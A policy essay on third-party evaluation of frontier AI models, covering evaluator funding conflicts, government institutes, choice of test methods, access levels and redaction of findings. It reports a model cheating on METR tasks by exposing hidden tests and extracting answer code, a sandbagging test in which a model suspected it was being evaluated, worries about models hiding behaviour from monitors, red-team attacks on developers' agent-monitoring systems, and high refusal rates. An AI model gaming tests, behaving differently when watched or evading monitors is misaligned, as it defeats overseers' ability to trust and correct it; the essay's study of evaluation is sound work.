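In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, but acknowledged in the same announcement that funding should in the long term come from pooled or government sources.

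The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice dedicated to Claude, so Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt the models that Faculty will test. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, its colleagues at Accenture would have to explain the flaw to clients they had persuaded to buy the model.

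The obvious precedent is Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Faculty has done nothing wrong, but it also combines assessment with other business.

Anthropic can reply that somebody has to do the work now. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and no non-profit can quickly supply people on the scale of a global consultancy. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement is non-exclusive, and Accenture will work with other developers in similar roles. That would spread Accenture's evaluation income across developers but would not remove the conflict. Constellation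 Research pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) that Accenture had announced a commercial partnership with OpenAI only days before announcing one with Anthropic.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture clearly fails that condition. Faculty's tests may well be competent and useful, and its staff may be severe critics, but an informed outsider has no reason to assume so. Anthropic should call Faculty a contractor for as long as the business group exists.

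### A commissioned benchmark and a test between rivals

Developers also pay for tests they do not run. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult original mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, far more than any earlier model. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch was reserving for its own checks. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

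There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But readers in December 2024 took the 25 per cent as a score on an outside benchmark, when OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and seen most of the answers, so the result should not have been called independent. Epoch did better in April 2025, when it tested the public version of o3 itself and reported a score of about 10 per cent, which was unfavourable to its funder. The gap had innocent explanations, including a different version of the model and less computing power. A developer can reasonably pay for a benchmark if the funding is public from the start and the developer never sees the problems that produce the headline score.

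Unlike an evaluator the developer pays, a rival has a motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

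A competitor is not independent, since it gains if the other company looks bad. The exchange also gave each side a reason to be polite, because each knew that the other was writing a report about it. A reader cannot tell which motive was stronger, so the most believable findings are those that went against the tester's interest. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models, and it seems to have gained nothing by saying so except some goodwill. Tests between rivals are worth having because each developer has tools and experience that few outsiders can match. But they are a poor substitute for testing by a third party, and either side can end them. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said that access for safety testing would continue.

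### Government institutes

A government institute does not need fees from developers and does not want to sell them anything. The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. But it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September 2026.

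In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although American bodies had received access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

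The policy did not last long. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute had access to the latest models again and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

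The institute is the most financially independent evaluator considered here, but it is politically vulnerable. A foreign government can shut it out even if the developer has no dispute with it. Its own government may also prefer good relations with the industry, since the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has been promoting Britain to technology companies as a place for innovation as well as security. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, had no trouble with access in September, but it works for an administration that has praised the companies for policing themselves. A government institute's findings can be trusted not to serve the developer's finances, but it would be unwise to rely on one institute alone, or on institutes in one country.

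### Who should pay, and who should choose

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the evaluators. Each large developer would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent, which they put at $10 million to $50 million. The fund would copy two of the four changes in Gujarat, the central payment and the removal of the client's choice, and it could start without a law. Developers seem able to afford it, since Anthropic's planned spending under the Accenture arrangement averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. But the fund would need contributions every year, and developers that disliked its managers' choices could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, to get the fund started, which makes the rules on who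 governs it especially important. The fund also could not force a developer to give evaluators access.

Philanthropy has paid for most of the field so far and can now supply large sums. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, although the commitments may arrive over several years. A large grant to METR does little for smaller evaluators. Donors can keep funding evaluators whose findings are unwelcome, and METR could not refuse fees without them. But donors can also lose interest, and they may have their own views about AI. Money is no longer METR's only constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers.

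A regulator that assigned evaluators would come closest to the Gujarat design, and it could also require developers to give them access. Most current proposals are weaker. The policy non-profit Fathom wants governments to license "independent verification organisations". Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight evaluators would depend on the laboratories for revenue and start approving whatever they were shown. His argument is convincing, but licensing alone may not solve the problem. Gujarat's auditors were all licensed under the old system, and plants still chose among them. A licence or a place on a state register shows that an evaluator meets a minimum standard, but a developer can still choose the most lenient evaluator that qualifies.

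Gujarat's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for a client also failed to prevent widespread false reporting, probably because a reputation for leniency helps auditors win new clients as well as keep existing ones. Koivula and Tlaie recommend that AI evaluators rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must. Rotation may still reduce the familiarity that builds up when evaluators work inside a company. But the field is so small that a developer could run out of qualified evaluators, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

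Banning other business between evaluators and developers is the easiest remedy to adopt, because either side can do it immediately. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services that American auditors could sell to the companies they audited. An equivalent rule for AI evaluators would currently exclude Accenture but not METR. It would not stop a developer from paying for an evaluation or choosing the evaluator.

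| Remedy | Does the developer stop paying the evaluator directly? | Does the developer stop choosing? | Can the developer still refuse access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Yes | Yes, if the fund is independent | Yes |
| Philanthropy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assignment by a regulator | Only with a levy or public money | Yes | No, if the law requires access |
| Rotation | No | Only for a time | Yes |
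| Ban on other business | No | No | Yes |

The pooled fund and the ban on other business are the best immediate choices, because they address different problems and need no legislation. Developers could start the fund with the money they would otherwise pay their own evaluators. In the longer run, only a legal right of access would remove evaluators' fear of being excluded, which affects METR and the British institute as much as any consultancy.

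### Do evaluators end up serving the companies?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, object to third-party evaluations altogether. They argue that evaluations reduce risk only if someone is required to act on a bad result, and that so far no one is. They know of no release that an outside evaluation has stopped. They also think evaluators have reversed the burden of proof, so that outsiders have to show a model is dangerous when the developer should have to show it is safe. They say evaluators avoid open conflict with the companies because they need the companies' permission and exchange staff with them, and that evaluators absorb money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for regulation. Even an honest report, they argue, helps the developer by giving the impression that someone is managing the risks.

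The companies' behaviour gives this argument some support. Reuters wrote in the report carried by CNA that AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down.

Evaluators and their defenders reply that regulation needs evidence and people who can gather it. A legislature can more easily require outside tests if competent testers already exist, and defenders credit evaluators with helping to bring about laws in Europe and several American states. They regard the movement of staff as a necessary drawback of hiring experts, as in financial regulation. METR says its purpose is to give the world early warnings backed by evidence, because danger might otherwise become obvious too late for anyone to respond. Its president, Chris Painter, says it is accountable to the public.

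The objection about the burden of proof is strong against capability tests, which can show that a model is dangerous but can hardly show that it is safe. It is weaker against reviews of a developer's risk argument. In 2026, for example, METR was asking Anthropic to prove its case when it wrote that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. The campaigners' other main point, that nobody has to act on a bad result, is largely true, but it is a criticism of governments more than of evaluators. It becomes fair to evaluators if they discourage stricter rules or let a company use their names to suggest an approval they never gave.

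## When should the evaluator choose its own method?

An evaluator can find only the problems its tests can detect. Whoever chooses the tests therefore influences the result, even if the evaluator takes no money from the developer.

### From repeating a test to choosing the risk

An evaluator with the least freedom repeats a test the developer designed and has already run. One with more freedom designs its own test for a question the developer has set, such as whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. An evaluator with full freedom also decides which risk to study and what result would count as dangerous.

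Most outside tests of unreleased models fall somewhere in between. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended because each team applies its own methods, but each evaluation concerns a particular capability and OpenAI coordinates them. A team contracted to look for deception can decide how to look for it, but cannot easily switch to investigating something it finds more worrying.

An evaluator may also have little control over a measurement but still decide what to conclude from it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before relied on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed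 up its own development?* METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. It also warned that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow, and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3. When Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, METR treated this as very weak evidence.

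How much freedom an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessments, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's work, so the assessor has to start from the developer's method. The most direct way is to rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. Because this is expensive, assessors usually rerun only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The Forum says that repeating a test often reveals subtle problems, such as errors in how the developer ran it or a score that changes with small variations in the prompt. But rerunning a test doesn't show whether it measures the right thing. An exam about pathogens, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology and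 give little evidence of whether a model could help build a weapon. Assessors can catch this flaw by reviewing the method without rerunning the test, though they will miss errors that appear only when the test runs. They can also review the whole argument from the results to the decision to release, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports, and look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But they can't tell from documents alone whether the safeguards perform under attack as the developer intended.

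Robustness tests check whether the developer's conclusion holds under a different method. The outside evaluator has to choose that method, since otherwise there would be only one. The Forum gives METR's tests of autonomy and Apollo Research's tests for scheming as examples. If several teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, readers can be more confident in it than if the teams had all rerun one test. The Forum also counts attempts to break a model's safeguards as robustness tests. It makes sense for the evaluator to choose the method for these too, because a real attacker would not follow a plan agreed with the developer.

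In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise that the developer's staff lack. For example, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to test ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on biological scenarios, using a version that would answer even harmful requests. The panel scored how much the answers would help an expert and how much they would help a novice. The specialists wrote the scenarios, but OpenAI set the question and used the scores in its own assessment. A developer can reasonably direct such work much as it directs its employees, as long as it does not later present the work as an outside check.

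OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 classifies evaluations differently, by the claim each supports. Much of it concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a realistic budget. To compare models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, it should try as hard as the attacker they are meant to stop. An evaluator could follow all these sensible rules without letting the developer choose anything. The playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. That is a large gap, because a developer's own idea of what to look for is probably least reliable there.

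### The case for free choice

Suppose there are twelve suitable tests for a particular danger, the model would fail three of them, and the evaluator has time to run four. Of the 495 ways to choose four tests from twelve, 126 include only tests that the model passes. If the evaluator picks at random, its chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − 126/495, or about 75 per cent. If the developer has already run all twelve tests and picks the four, it can choose four that the model passes, which reduces the chance to zero.

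Everything in the evaluator's report could still be true. The evaluator ran four suitable tests, scored them properly and saw four passes. A reader who checked its finances and arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

Partial control by the developer also affects the chance of finding a failure. If the developer names two tests that it knows the model will pass, and the evaluator picks two more at random from the remaining ten, that chance is about 53 per cent. An evaluator with time to run six random tests would find a failure about 91 per cent of the time.

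Evaluators do not pick tests at random, and a good one should do better than 75 per cent. If experience with other models allowed it to narrow the twelve tests to six that included all three failures, any four of those six would contain at least one failure. A poor evaluator could do worse than chance, for instance by choosing the tests that were easiest to run. The argument for free choice therefore assumes that the evaluator has some skill.

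An evaluator has reason to choose its own method even when the developer is honest. A developer that has used a test throughout a model's development has probably fixed the failures that the test revealed. If it then recommends that test to an outside evaluator because the test is familiar and works reliably, it has, in good faith, chosen a test that the model will probably pass.

Choosing which risks to evaluate matters even more than choosing the tests, because nobody will find a danger that no test covers. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments mostly examine what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, while few examine the company's risk governance or safety culture. They also found that neither companies nor evaluators usually publish detailed threat models, which describe how a particular harm could occur. Without these, readers cannot easily tell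 what the tests left out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that if evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, the purpose of evaluation will stay narrow and centred on the developer.

Even an evaluator that chooses its own tests may use the developer's threshold. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used its own tasks but judged the model partly against the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This is useful because the public wants to know whether a company is keeping to its own rules, but it does not show whether OpenAI set the level in the right place.

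### The case for a fixed method

If every evaluator uses a different method or token budget, nobody can compare the results. METR's time horizons are useful largely because METR applies the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses to every model in a batch. When it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models with the new setup.

Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fairer, but that harness may suit one model better than another. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used "compaction", a way of preserving the relevant context as an exchange grows. A comparison without compaction would have been uniform but understated what GPT-5.5 could do. An evaluator should therefore not present a score from a standard comparison as the most that a model can achieve.

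Someone other than the developer can choose the method. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies give their internal tests to outside organisations. These organisations would run the tests on many companies' models and publish the results, but keep the tests private. Each developer would then face tests designed by its rivals. That seems better than letting each company set the terms of its own model's evaluation, though the outside organisations would have to watch for tests that favour the company that wrote them.

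An evaluator also needs a fixed method to check one exact claim. Suppose a developer says that its model completes 18 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, just below its threshold of 20 per cent. A score from a harder or easier test would neither confirm nor refute this claim. To find out whether the developer reported its result correctly, the evaluator must run the same test under the same conditions. Developers do not always commit to such replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of only 25 per cent for replication by third parties. The developer had promised to work with outsiders only where it thought this necessary, and it had not committed to having anyone repeat its evaluations.

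The remaining argument for a fixed method is that evaluators can be biased too. Suppose that a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm in any one test. An evaluator that runs twenty independent tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one alarm. If it hopes to find danger, it can publish that alarm and leave out the other nineteen results. An evaluator can prevent this by writing down its method before it starts and publishing every result. It can still choose any method it likes, as long as it doesn't change the method after seeing the scores.

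Honest evaluators also make mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that the human times that define its scale come from a very small and biased sample. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work: all are scored automatically, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests.

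METR's later work gives the critics some support. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's original method had serious limits even though METR had been free to choose it. Witkin could point to many of those limits because METR had publicly described its tasks.

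### One model, three time horizons

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far a result can depend on one decision by the evaluator. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon at 50 per cent reliability, but it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

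| How METR treated the cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated; the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each treatment has something in its favor. Counting cheating as a failure seems right because the model has not done the task, although it might have done it honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives credit for a trick, but finding an exploit is also a skill, and a worrying one. Leaving the cases out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, even though this treatment seems neutral.

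Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that if METR had published only the lowest figure, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The highest figure alone, nearly seven working weeks, would have suggested an alarming leap. The confidence interval would not have warned readers, because it covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule and not the effect of switching to another. METR's interval for its standard rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates.

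METR handled this well. It already had a standard rule, so nobody could accuse it of picking 11.3 hours to please OpenAI. It also published the alternatives and said that none of the three figures was robust. After its own method failed, METR relied partly on the developer's data. It used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research.

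Statistical noise adds to these difficulties. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit.

Evaluators should therefore disclose their own choices as fully as they would expect developers to disclose theirs. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report the claim they tested, the model version, the harness and the budget. It also asks them to report how they checked for problems that could distort the score, including refusals, faulty tasks, and test answers that the model had seen in training. Evaluators should also report the tests they ran but did not use, and the risks they considered but left out. Some of this may have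 to stay private for security reasons, but scoring rules almost never need to.

One check in the playbook concerns "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly in a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52 per cent of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. The model might have behaved differently if it had not suspected a test. Apollo could raise this doubt only because OpenAI had let it read the reasoning.

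### What free choice is worth without access

An evaluator with only black-box access can choose only methods that use nothing but the model's inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that such testing can miss things because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The result therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

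With "grey-box" access, an evaluator gets limited use of the model's internal workings. It may see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, so it can estimate, without asking the same question thousands of times, how often a dangerous answer would occur. It may also fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. "White-box" access is the most complete, and lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's activations (its internal signals as it works). This may help to show whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

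The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and his co-authors propose three levels, which they match to phrases in the code:

| Level | Access to the model | Main additional information | Time | Phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's reasoning, versions without safety training, and the option to turn off filters | System prompt, list of safeguards, basic statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
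| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations and full access to the safety filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues present the match with the code as their interpretation and accept that others may read it differently. Even AL1 requires more than many evaluators have received. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is usually too short to design a new test or rerun one that failed. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly offer AL2 now. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also doubt that one kind of access can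 replace another, because an evaluator that cannot see inside a model will struggle to find a backdoor even with extensive documentation.

Some risks lie outside the model. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. An outsider with only a black-box interface to Claude could hardly have done the same work. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It worried that further training might teach models to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, and wrote that an ordinary test before release could not rule this out.

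Deeper access creates security risks. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture that the developer regards as trade secrets. An evaluator with access to gradients, which show how changes to a model's parameters would affect its output, might reconstruct parts of the model. A leaked record of successful attacks on the safeguards would help criminals, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, or having evaluators work on site. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues believe that such measures are probably sufficient, though much of their evidence comes from other industries, where the secrets are different.

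The developer should not decide alone whether a request is too burdensome. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the developer provide any further information an evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator. This is better than leaving each request to the developer's discretion, as OpenAI's pilot with Transluce does. With a written reason, the evaluator can at least tell whether the developer is protecting confidential information or avoiding embarrassment.

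### Keeping the tests from the developer

In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs to know about the model and its training. The developer needs to be sure that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling the model securely. The simplest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but this may reveal the tests.

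A developer that has seen a test can accidentally spoil it. If the questions end up in the training data, the next model may remember the answers, and its score will no longer measure its ability. Some tests also contain dangerous information, especially in biology and hacking. Even a developer that never sees the questions could improve its score if it knows how the evaluator calculates it. For example, if the evaluator counts only how many harmful requests a filter catches, the developer can make the filter block almost everything.

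Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen knew the official test procedure in detail, so its software could recognise the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. At other times, the emission controls worked less well. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and the model runs on its own servers.

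Evaluators currently have to trust developers to keep their tests private. OpenAI has offered some of them "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they send to the model, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. As a precaution, the creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one. White-box access can increase the risk to the tests, because developers worried about model theft will want to run the evaluator's code on their own machines.

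The proposed technical solutions are still at an early stage. Secure hardware could let an evaluator run private tests on a private model, but the demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss could handle only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. They knew of no work towards a cryptographic proof that a developer was not recording the tests. A neutral intermediary that could see both sides' secrets would need no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust it.

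A reasonable objection to secret tests is that the public cannot check their quality. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could examine evaluators, and that tests in less sensitive fields could be more open. An evaluator could also publish its scoring rules and some sample tasks, and release old tasks once it has replaced them.

Developers say they could help more if they knew the evaluator's method. After METR's early test of Claude, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. This is plausible, because nobody knows a model better than the people who trained it. But Anthropic could have given METR more information about Claude without seeing the tests. METR might have spent some time rediscovering what Anthropic already knew, but that seems worthwhile to get a result that the developer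 had no chance to prepare for.

### When the developer may fix the method

A developer can reasonably choose the method when it wants an outsider to check one of its claims. It should state the claim in advance and show the evaluator the results of every test it could have chosen. In the example of the twelve tests, the developer would do little harm by picking four if the evaluator could see that the model had failed three of the others. The evaluator should also be free to criticise the method in its report and to add its own tests.

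Comparisons between models need a fixed method too, but no company being compared should set it alone. When an evaluation supplements the developer's own testing, the developer can direct the work as it likes.

Sometimes a developer has to choose the method because few outsiders could do the work, as OpenAI argued when it asked reviewers only to assess its gpt-oss tests. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could see where the reviewers had disagreed with it. The lack of capable outsiders will become a weaker justification as evaluators get more money and computing power, and a developer that relies on it repeatedly could lend them the equipment they need.

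A developer that chooses the evaluation method should claim only what that method supports. If an outsider reran its biological tests and got the same scores, the developer can say so, but it should not say that the outsider "independently evaluated" the model's biological risk, because the outsider never considered whether those were the right tests. Similarly, the developer should not describe an outside review of the method as a test of the model, or present advice from an expert panel as agreement with the decision to release it.

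If an evaluator with only black-box access did not find a dangerous capability, the developer can say so, and should add how long the evaluator looked and what it could see. The developer should not announce that the model lacks the capability, even if the evaluator chose every test. If the developer chose which tests to disclose after seeing the results, it should not cite the evaluation as outside evidence.

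## What may be left out of a published evaluation, and who should decide?

An evaluator that chose its own method may still be unable to publish everything it found. How much an omission matters depends on what is left out. A published account can omit any of six things: the fact that an evaluation took place, its scope, its method, its results, the evidence behind them, or the evaluator's conclusions.

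Keeping the whole evaluation secret does the most damage, because people can't ask about a test they don't know exists. Hiding the scope is nearly as bad. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and each review's title in METR's *Updates* names the section it covers. Without those titles, a reader could easily assume METR had checked all 186 pages of the report.

Leaving out some of the evidence harms readers less than leaving out the conclusion. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that it had seen no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop the models improving over the next 12 months, but that its view of these obstacles had changed several times and it was not confident in the conclusion, Infobae reported. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential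 RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and how unsure it is, but they cannot check its analysis for mistakes.

### Reasons for withholding

The best reason for secrecy is that some findings would help people do harm. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that publishing everything about successful jailbreaks would give attackers instructions. It also says that evaluators cannot safely release test questions with detailed answers about making weapons. They can instead explain how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps add invented examples. For jailbreaks, they can say that the safeguards failed, how much effort it took and whether the developer has fixed the problem. The advice sets no time limits on secrecy. A jailbreak could reasonably stay secret until the developer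 has fixed it and newer models resist it too, but instructions for a weapon may have to stay secret permanently.

Weaknesses in a developer's own security need to be kept secret for less time. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR disclosed that these existed but did not explain how to use them. Once OpenAI has fixed them, there is much less reason to hide the details. A deadline is still necessary, because otherwise a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that would be a sensible starting point here.

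Trade secrets are harder, because the same facts may be both commercially valuable and important for judging the risk. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave two reasons for the heavy redactions in METR's assessment: the causes of the speed-up in AI development were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

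The second reason concerns the public interest and is plausible, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic, since it covers exactly what the company would want to hide from its competitors anyway. One test is whether the developer would show the material to a regulator that could keep it confidential. A developer worried only about publishing a roadmap should have no objection. Trade secrecy can justify withholding training methods, the amount of computing power and details of a model's design, but not how dangerous the model is. The secrecy should also expire, because rivals working on the same problems will probably find many of the same methods. A year seems long enough for most trade secrets.

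Publishing a test can spoil it, just as showing it to the developer can. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators have to hold back a large share of the questions, because a developer could use the released ones to generate similar questions for training. The evaluator should release what it withheld when it retires the test. Until then, it can publish the score and its uncertainty without revealing any questions. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may not be any better.

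Privacy protects customers whose conversations with a model appear in the evidence, and employees who talk to evaluators. According to CNA, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An employee who says that managers ignored a warning needs protection from the employer more than from the public. Names and details that would identify someone on a small team can stay secret permanently. Evaluators can usually report what people said in aggregate, as METR did when it published the average self-reported productivity gain among Anthropic's staff.

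Developers also want to keep unreleased products quiet. This can justify withholding a model's name, features and launch date until its release, but not leaving the model out of the analysis, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times, and explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gave the months in which their training finished, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had supplied these codenames for the purpose, and they differed from the ones it used internally, so readers learned about the trend without learning about the products.

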